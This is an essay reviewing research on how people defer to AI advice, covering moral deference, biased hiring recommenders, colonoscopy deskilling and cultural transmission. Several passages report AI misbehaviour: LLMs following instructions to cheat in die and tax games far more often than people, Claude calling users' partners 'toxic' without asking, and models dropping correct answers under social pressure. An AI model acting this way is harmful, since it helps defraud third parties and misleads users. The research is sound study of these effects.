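Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, so these experiments can't show how often deference leads people to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with agreed answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

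Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven such puzzles, most of them with the option of asking a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73% of the time. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

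About 80% of the people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it, but fewer were misled, because the wrong answer was one that people tend to give on their own. In the first experiment, people without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot consulted it about half the time, and got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it wasn't. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, a wrong answer cut their success rate from 46% to about 19%. So of the roughly 80 in every 100 who adopted the wrong answer, only about 27 would have got the puzzle right without it.

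Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising research from its own business school, concludes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." Yet people with the chatbot averaged about 51% accuracy over both kinds of trial, five points better than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. More worryingly, they were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall reliably when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

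The participants also may not have been deferring. The wrong answers came with explanations, so participants may instead have been convinced by a bad but plausible argument. Repeating the study with answers alone would help to distinguish deference from persuasion.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The share who followed wrong advice fell from 80% to 58%. People can evidently check a chatbot more carefully when they have an incentive and get feedback they can learn from. They rarely get such feedback on moral advice, since nobody marks Tom's decision about the laptop as correct or incorrect.

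### Users who ask for verdicts

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, studied AI use outside the laboratory, where people choose what to ask. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking among other things for users who handed over value judgements. In moderate cases, users regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or whether they were good people. In severe cases, they did so systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

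Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The problem was concentrated in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. In the conversations about values, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed it. Claude often answered by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.

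Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. However, they could detect distortion only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and a person who has fully adopted a chatbot's values has no reason to do so. The transcripts also can't show that these users deferred to the chatbot. People ask their friends "Am I wrong?" too, and a user who accepts the answer may have found the reasons for it convincing.

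The researchers don't treat deference as a harm in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and this is a problem only if the result doesn't fit the patient's own values. On this view, Tom has lost nothing if he cares about keeping promises and the chatbot helped him keep one.

### Why philosophers object to moral deference

Many philosophers think Tom has lost something. Alison Hills gave the standard example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Few people would find her trust odd if she had asked whether a mushroom was poisonous.

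Sarah McGrath named this contrast in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). "Pure" means the person already has the relevant facts and defers only about what is right. If moral questions have correct answers, and some people are better at finding them, it is hard to see why deferring to those people should be any stranger than deferring to a mushroom expert.

Hills's answer can be set out as an argument with two premises:

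1. It matters that people understand why actions are right or wrong, as well as judging correctly which ones are.
2. Deferring gives a person the judgement without the understanding.
3. So a person who habitually defers on moral questions is missing something that matters, even if the adviser is always right.

Hills uses "understanding" to mean a set of abilities, such as explaining a judgement in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. Maya showed both. Understanding lets people deal with situations nobody has advised them on, justify their actions to those affected, and act for the right reasons. Maya kept her promise for her uncle's sake, which is a better reason than Tom's.

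The premise that deference leaves people without understanding is easier to question. Tom may work out afterwards why the chatbot was right, as a student who copies a proof may later see how it works. The argument therefore has to be about habit, because someone who always asks again never needs to work out why an answer is right. Landes and colleagues' third experiment bears on the premise, since people who respond to a recommendation as much as to reasons probably don't learn much from the reasons.

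Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that Tom should have ignored the chatbot. Without the chatbot, he might have sold the laptop to the stranger.

### Relying on a better-placed adviser

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) points out that people ask for moral advice all the time, often for good reasons. A woman who is furious with her sister may know that she can't judge their quarrel fairly, so asking a calmer friend shows good judgement. Sliwa argues that when taking moral advice seems odd, something other than the advice usually troubles us. If a man had to ask whether he may hit his children, we would be troubled that he didn't already know.

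In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines someone who tends to support his country's wars and later realises that they were unjust, while a friend judges them better at the time. Enoch argues that he should defer to the friend about the next war, because deciding for himself would make him more likely to support an unjust war, and other people would suffer for it. Enoch accepts that someone who defers may lack moral understanding of his own, but he denies that people may pursue that understanding by putting others at risk.

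This reply seems right within limits, and it is compatible with Hills's conclusion. Tom owes his uncle fair treatment more than he owes himself an education. The reply is strongest for urgent decisions that mainly affect other people, and weakest when a person has time to think and will face similar decisions for years.

It also assumes that people can tell who is better placed. McGrath later noted that this is hard to check. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can judge an adviser's moral record only by our own moral judgement, which is what was in doubt. Enoch's war supporter avoids this problem because, in hindsight, he came to agree with his friend about the earlier wars. Few people have such evidence about a chatbot, and the adults who followed AdviceAI after its tips on potted plants ignored the evidence they had. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take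 Moral Advice from ChatGPT* mentions research in which people rated an AI's moral reasoning above a human's, but cautions that people don't always recognise good advice.

A better-placed adviser should also change its mind when given good reasons and keep its view otherwise. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models by telling them that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. None of the models was newer or stronger than the leading systems of 2025. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the remark favoured the right answer, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

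On moral questions, the models initially agreed with the test's official answers only half the time, as they would have by guessing. If their answers were unrelated to the official ones, they would switch toward the official answers and away from them equally often, whatever the cause. Kim and Flanigan's inference that the models couldn't tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure would then not follow. Many models did give up a moral answer when the user offered no reason at all, though GPT-4o did so much less often than most. A user who argues with a compliant chatbot until it agrees, and then takes its agreement as confirmation, is deferring to her own judgement.

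### One adviser for everybody

Landes and colleagues list further objections to moral deference, including Iskra Fileva's argument that people who defer contribute less to their community's moral thinking. A calculation that goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785 shows how large that loss could be.

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

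P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The result is about 98%. If they all follow an adviser who is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, which gives each of them a good reason to defer. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, so the group makes about five times as many mistakes.

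How much worse depends on how many of them do it:

| People who follow the adviser | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

A few followers improve the group's decisions slightly, because they add some well-informed votes and the others can outvote them when the adviser is wrong. With 20 followers, outvoting them is hard, since 51 of the remaining 81 people would have to get the answer right.

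All this depends on independent errors, and people's moral errors often aren't independent, because people grow up with the same prejudices and read the same newspapers. Suppose that each person has a 70% chance of being right on four questions out of five, but that a shared prejudice cuts this to 20% on the fifth. The average person is still right 60% of the time. But the majority gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the others wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more voters wouldn't help. This group would do better to follow the adviser who is right 90% of the time.

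Such an adviser may not exist. An LLM could have picked up the same prejudice from its training text, and then it too would be right at most 80% of the time. Independent judges also have an advantage that the majority's score doesn't reflect. Even on the questions where prejudice misleads most people, about 20 of the 101 would get the answer right, and they could eventually persuade the rest, as opponents of slavery did. If everyone follows one adviser and it is wrong, nobody in the group holds the right view.

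The calculation applies only where a question has a right answer. Many norms, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, work as long as everyone follows the same one, and a shared adviser might even help people do that.

### Children have to start by deferring

A four-year-old can't work out why she mustn't tell her grandmother that the present was ugly. She accepts the rule from her parents and may learn the reasons later. Hills's argument has less force against a young child's deference, because the child isn't giving up an understanding she could otherwise have used. Sharma and colleagues also regard children's deference to their parents as appropriate.

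Landes and colleagues cite research showing that young children, like adults, weigh what others tell them against what they already know. But young children know less about moral questions, so they have less to weigh advice against. An adult who gets bad advice from a chatbot about a promise can compare it with her own experience of making and breaking promises, while a child who learned about promises from the same chatbot would be checking its advice against what it told her earlier.

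The usual justification for children's deference is that it leads to independence. Parents explain more as a child grows, and they expect her to argue and eventually to disagree. A chatbot could do some of this, and might be more patient with repeated questions. But it would have to explain its reasons and ask for the child's, as the hint-giving maths tutor in Turkey did with equations. A child who only wants to know what to do has no reason to ask for this. Her parents also see how she uses their advice, and can correct her when she applies it badly.

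Shared error is also a bigger concern when children defer to a handful of chatbots than when they defer to their parents. A generation of children has millions of different parents, whose mistakes partly cancel out, though far from completely, because parents share many prejudices. With only a few chatbots, children would have fewer different mistakes to compare.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether children defer to a machine about right and wrong or understand its reasons. Researchers could adapt the AdviceAI design to test this. A robot would tell some children to keep a friend's secret, and tell others the same thing but add that the friend would be upset if people knew. All the children would then hear about a friend whose secret is that an older child keeps hurting him. Those who had understood the reason should be more willing to tell an adult than those who had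 only accepted the rule. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the children who deferred at first had since come to understand the rule.

### The dispute of November 2026

The same disagreement reached the leaders of AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of handing "life-critical" decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

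Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

Supporters of handing over decisions argue much as Enoch does. If driverless cars kill fewer people, drivers who insist on steering put others at risk for the sake of their own independence. Amodei objects to AI government on other grounds, comparing it to autocracy, which may be efficient but deprives people of self-determination. His objection would hold even if everybody understood the machine's reasons and agreed with them, since citizens can agree with a dictator's decision and still object that nobody elected him.

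Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for driving, where nearly everyone wants the car to arrive safely. It is less clear for tasks that contain a value judgement. A hospital that asks an AI system to rank its waiting list has given it a task, but the ranking depends on how much weight one patient's pain should have relative to another's chance of recovery.

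## AI advice and delegation in workplaces

People at work often use AI systems that somebody else chose, for tasks they have to finish that day. A clerk who books patients from a ranked waiting list, for example, may never notice that the ranking contains a value judgement. Colleagues then see the results of this work. If recruiters keep interviewing the candidates their software recommends, new staff learn who gets interviewed at that company (a descriptive norm) and may come to think that those are the people who should be interviewed.

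Most experiments on AI at work measure what people do rather than what they think others should do, so they are better evidence of how AI could change a workplace's norms than of whether it has changed them.

### Choosing whom to interview

Software that screens job applications can be biased, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard by having 528 people in the United States act as recruiters. For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men whose work histories earlier raters had judged about equally good. Two of them were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Names and memberships, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated the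 candidates' race.

Participants filled the first vacancy without AI. They then filled three more with AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or completely one-sided, in random order. The moderate bias either matched that of three real language models, which had favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time in a simulation, or reversed it. Participants had to choose three of the four suitable candidates, so they had to favour one group. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose more White than non-White candidates.

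| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People followed the recommender's bias whatever its direction, and when the bias was moderate, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Human review therefore removed hardly any of the bias.

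Following the recommendation was a reasonable way for participants to break a tie, because the four candidates were about equally good. The experiment didn't test whether people would have followed the software to a clearly worse candidate. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, and these participants had very little evidence that the software was wrong. Even a recommender that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time.

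Evidence of bias builds up quickly over many vacancies. The chance that random picks produce the two White candidates ten times in a row is (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. But a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time may never see that pattern. A company that relies on human review would do better to also have somebody check the totals across vacancies.

The software influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. They were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only the other group. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link race with status. Taking the test seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically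 significant.

The participants were online workers, and some were not reading closely. They chose the unsuitable candidate in 15% of the original trials, and the researchers excluded those trials. Professional recruiters might be more careful, or they might be busier and rely on the software more.

### Errors that outlast the machine

The hiring experiment ended while the software was still making recommendations. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) also tested people after the AI's help had ended. In three experiments, people performed a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. When those people later did the task unaided, they made the same errors.

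A later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong about one particular type. They judged ten samples of that type with its recommendations, then five without, to measure the bias they had picked up from it. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced this bias. Warnings had no effect on people using the slanted writing assistants, perhaps because people can check advice about a tissue sample against the sample itself, but have nothing comparable for an opinion about the death penalty.

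An error inherited from an AI system meets the test of independence because people keep making it without the system. It isn't yet a norm, since someone who misreads a tissue sample has a false belief about the tissue, not a view about what others should do. It could become a norm in a laboratory where experienced staff train newcomers. If a trainee reads the sample correctly and her supervisor tells her "that's not how we read these", the supervisor is enforcing a rule that began as a software error, even if neither of them ever saw the software make it.

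AI systems can also learn people's errors and pass them on to other people. Glickman and Sharot studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The answers were slightly biased, and an AI system trained on them was more biased. New participants then judged the faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Over time, they became more biased too. The bias didn't grow when people interacted only with other people.

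One simple way for software to amplify a bias is to give the most common answer every time. Suppose recruiters choosing between two equally good candidates pick the man 55 times in 100. Software that learns to predict their choice will pick the man every time, because that is the best single guess. If new recruiters follow it in a fifth of such cases and otherwise choose as before, they will pick the man 64 times in 100. A company that trains its next system on these decisions will be teaching it a stronger preference than any of its original recruiters had. (The numbers are invented, and real systems don't always behave this way.)

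### Asking a machine to cheat

A manager can encourage fraud without explicitly asking for it by telling an accountant to "make the numbers work". In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people instruct machines in the same way. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

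One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | What a cheat had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Program, with rules | Specify a lie, such as reporting 6 when the die shows 1 | About 75% |
| Program, with training data | Pick an example set containing inflated reports | About 50% |
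| Program, with a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people did the same task, but those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that cheating makes most people uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as honest. Somebody who writes "if 1, report 6" has to acknowledge that she is lying. With the dial, she states only what she wants and the program determines which lies to tell, so she can tell herself and others that she never told it to cheat.

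The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the "accuracy" end, counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, about what the experiment found. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the false reports instead, so the way they counted honesty can't fully explain them. The training-data result is also harder to explain by random choice, because people in that group had only three options and were still honest far less often than people who wrote rules.

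In the die game, the only way to increase profit was to lie. Most goals at work can be met honestly, so a sales manager who tells an AI agent to raise revenue has a better excuse than the participants had. She may also not know what the agent did. If she had to approve its methods as well as its target, it would be harder for her to stay ignorant.

### A subordinate who doesn't refuse

People can also give an LLM instructions in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of a machine than of a person. But LLMs followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply. They also ran a version in which participants reported their earnings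 for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while LLMs followed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are weak evidence about products in late 2026. The findings on how to reduce cheating may hold up better. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's message, was much more effective than a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". To use such bans, an employer would have to think of each kind of cheating in advance.

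AI that complies with fraudulent requests could weaken the norm against fraud even if nobody's opinion of fraud changes. A manager who asks a clerk to falsify a tax return risks a refusal, and perhaps weeks of tension at work. That risk helps keep the norm in place. If software does the clerk's job, the manager no longer has to face anyone who disapproves. However, the software may keep a record of the request, which the clerk might not have done.

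*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to choose another person to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give least away. The study itself found that people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. Perhaps choosing an agent made them plan for the whole game instead of reacting to each round. Delegating a decision to a machine does not necessarily make people selfish, since much depends on the task and on how they give their instructions.

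### What people expect of an LLM acting for somebody else

People affected by a decision that someone delegated to an AI may not accept the delegation as an excuse. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured what 2,658 people in Britain and the United States considered appropriate when an LLM handled money on somebody's behalf. They paid participants a bonus for guessing the most common answer among the others, which gave participants a reason to report what they thought other people approved of. The answers are therefore better evidence of an injunctive norm than answers to an ordinary opinion poll.

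In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of splitting £10 with a stranger who had no say. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had left it to an LLM. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), they rated eight of the 11 splits lower when an LLM made them. The differences were small. The largest, for giving away £4, was about 0.21, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale.

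Even the equal split scored 0.20 lower when it came from an LLM. An equal split is not stingy, so some people presumably objected to handing over the decision at all.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated behavior in a game where one player offers the other a share of some money, and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Participants considered it no more acceptable to reject a stingy offer from an LLM than one from a person, but more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half the money if it came from an LLM. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a machine give away too much of its user's money. When the LLM decided whether to reject an offer, the ratings didn't differ reliably from those for a person.

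People may therefore be more comfortable with an LLM that turns down an unfair deal than with one that proposes the terms. For example, a company could let an LLM flag an unfair division of bonuses but leave the division to a manager. The evidence comes from two one-off games, though, and may not apply to colleagues dividing bonuses, who have a history together and will keep working with each other.

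### Doctors working without the software

An employee can't challenge a machine's mistake if she has lost the skill to see it. Psychologists use the term "deskilling" for losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

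Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from about three months before its introduction and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

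The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against assuming that AI alone was responsible.

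A heavier workload is one alternative explanation, since doctors who are examining many more patients may look less carefully, with or without AI. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 after, including those done with AI, even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. It also found no drop in advanced adenomas, which averaged about 0.06 per patient in both periods, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest drop.

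In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records these without waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
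|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once it was gone, their results were about the same as before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover after it ends. If so, the Polish doctors had lost the habit of looking carefully more than the ability to find adenomas. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a 95%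 confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop therefore seems unlikely, but six doctors are too few to rule it out.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring because detection without AI didn't decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that the doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could hide any loss of skill from using AI.

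Doctors also disagree about whether losing some unaided skill would be bad. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software watches for polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the software breaks down or gives misleading results, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

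Practising without the software would also help with norms. If everyone on a ward sometimes works unaided, staff can point out when the software has missed something, and their colleagues expect them to do so. However, spotting a polyp is a visual skill, and moral judgement may not fade in the same way. A nurse who lets software decide which patients to see first still argues about fairness with her family and friends.

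### Good advice, and people who ignore it

Refusing machine advice has drawbacks too. Across 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors detected adenomas in an average of 8.1 percentage points more patients with AI than without. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that software also makes doctors more consistent with each other in scoring how clean the bowel is. The same review notes a 39% rise in the removal of one kind of polyp, which may mean unnecessary procedures for some patients.

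The trials may overstate the benefit. If the doctors in them had become less careful when working without AI, as in Poland, part of the 8.1-point gap would come from worse work on the days without it. Many studies of ordinary practice have found no benefit.

Hiring software can reduce existing human bias. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening cut the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with recruiters reading CVs themselves. Wilson's participants would presumably have followed a fair recommender as readily as a biased one. Whether that willingness helps or harms an employer depends on the quality of the software, which recruiters often can't judge.

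Workers sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it would help them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false alarms could be exhausting. But the study didn't measure how often doctors dismissed correct alerts, so the experienced doctors may instead have had less to gain. It is also not irrational for a doctor to ignore an alert because the last ten were wrong.

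### From childhood use to conduct at work

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study of young people entering a profession. For three months, 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19 worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then considered an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. Their adviser first recommended the choice with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and about half the cadets shifted towards it. The robot and the human were about equally influential. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, most of those cadets shifted again, often back to their original position.

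Three months of working together evidently didn't give the robot lasting influence over the cadets' judgement. They may have weighed each argument as it came, or gone along with whatever their adviser had said last. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might also have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

None of these workplace experiments followed people from childhood, and chatbots are still too new for a full test. The idea that growing up with AI makes people more deferential or less honest at work is therefore a hypothesis. For it to be true, childhood use would have to create a habit that lasts into adulthood and carries over from homework and friendships to a job with its own rules and a boss.

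To find out whether using chatbots in childhood affects how people use AI at work, researchers could assign schools by lottery to have an AI tutor or not, measure pupils' habits beforehand, and test the same people again in their first jobs. In the tests, participants could choose job candidates with a biased recommender, correct a machine's visible mistakes, and instruct a program that could cheat for them. The researchers would also need to compare people who use AI equally often as adults, because people who used chatbots a lot as children will probably still use them a lot, and a difference at work could come entirely from their current use. Comparing heavy and light users at 25 wouldn't be enough without the lottery, because they may also have had different parents and schools.

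Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who follow the machine's wrong advice. If these were 60% and 65%, each group would need about 1,470 people at the end of the ten years, and more at the start because many would drop out. Pupils at the same school also resemble each other, which raises the number further. El Salvador has enough pupils, but its government wants every public school to join the programme soon, so a lottery for early places would let one group start only a little before the other.

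On the other hand, people who have been catching chatbots' mistakes since they were nine might be quicker than their managers to question a shortlist.

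## From individual change to shared and lasting norms

In a hypothetical office of 50 people, nobody goes home before the manager does. One evening, 40 of them each ask a chatbot whether it is rude to leave on time, and the chatbot persuades them all that it isn't. The next day, all 50 still wait for the manager to leave. Each of the 40 has changed her mind, but she still expects the others to stay and to think badly of her if she doesn't. In Bicchieri's terms, the norm survives because both expectations that support it are intact.

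If a staff poll showed that 80% see nothing wrong with leaving on time, everyone might start leaving by six, even though the poll gave them no new argument for doing so. A chatbot could have a similar effect if it told each person that most of her colleagues agreed with her. People might even infer that their colleagues agreed if they knew that everyone in the office had asked the same chatbot.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that one person acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers, though people acting together can. In a family or group of friends, however, one member can greatly influence how the others behave. If so, AI could change how a family talks at dinner well before it changes how strangers behave on a bus.

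A few machines can sometimes change how a group behaves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small share of bots behaving partly at random helped people in a network coordinate. But those people were responding to one another's moves, and the office workers can't see one another's chats.

In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) suggest three signs that a phrase from a machine has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, expect it from one another, and write it into templates or marking schemes. Researchers could look for these signs. In a hypothetical case, teachers borrow a chatbot's wording for feedback, put it into the marking criteria, and then take marks off pupils who write differently. Nobody involved needs to know that the wording came from a machine.

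### Machines in cultural evolution

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat culture as information that people get from one another and that affects their behaviour. Culture changes through variation (new ideas appear), transmission (people learn them) and selection (some spread and others die out). Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that intelligent machines now affect all three. A chatbot might come up with a new way of apologising by text message and teach it to millions of people, while a recommender system determines which apologies they see from others. People also select among machines, for instance when they rate a chatbot's answers and developers train it on the ratings.

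Their best example of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied AlphaGo and also began to find moves that neither it nor earlier players had used.

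*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes the process of transmission itself. The comparison is useful even for readers who reject the paper's further claim that large models aren't intelligent agents, since a machine could be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent.

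Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will make societies more alike or more fragmented. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which favours sameness. For example, a chatbot will probably describe a white wedding better than the marriage customs of a small hill community. But developers could build models that represent different perspectives and have them debate. Print has editors, peer review and libel law only because people worked for a long time to establish them.

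Print also standardised language through dictionaries and schoolbooks, whose authors people could name and argue with. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that LLMs could have much the same effect without anyone writing down a standard.

### What people keep after the machine has gone

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would keep using a strategy discovered by an AI after the AI was gone. The 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. A player who always took the best immediate move could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who accepted three early losses of 50 points each could reach moves worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650 in total. Most people never discover this strategy because they avoid losses.

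The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had trained on the game. From the second generation on, each participant saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

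One of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. People in all 15 mixed populations learned it from the machines, and in nine of those populations it lasted to the end, although the last three generations had never watched a machine play. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of participants described the strategy in notes that no other player would read, which indicates that many understood it.

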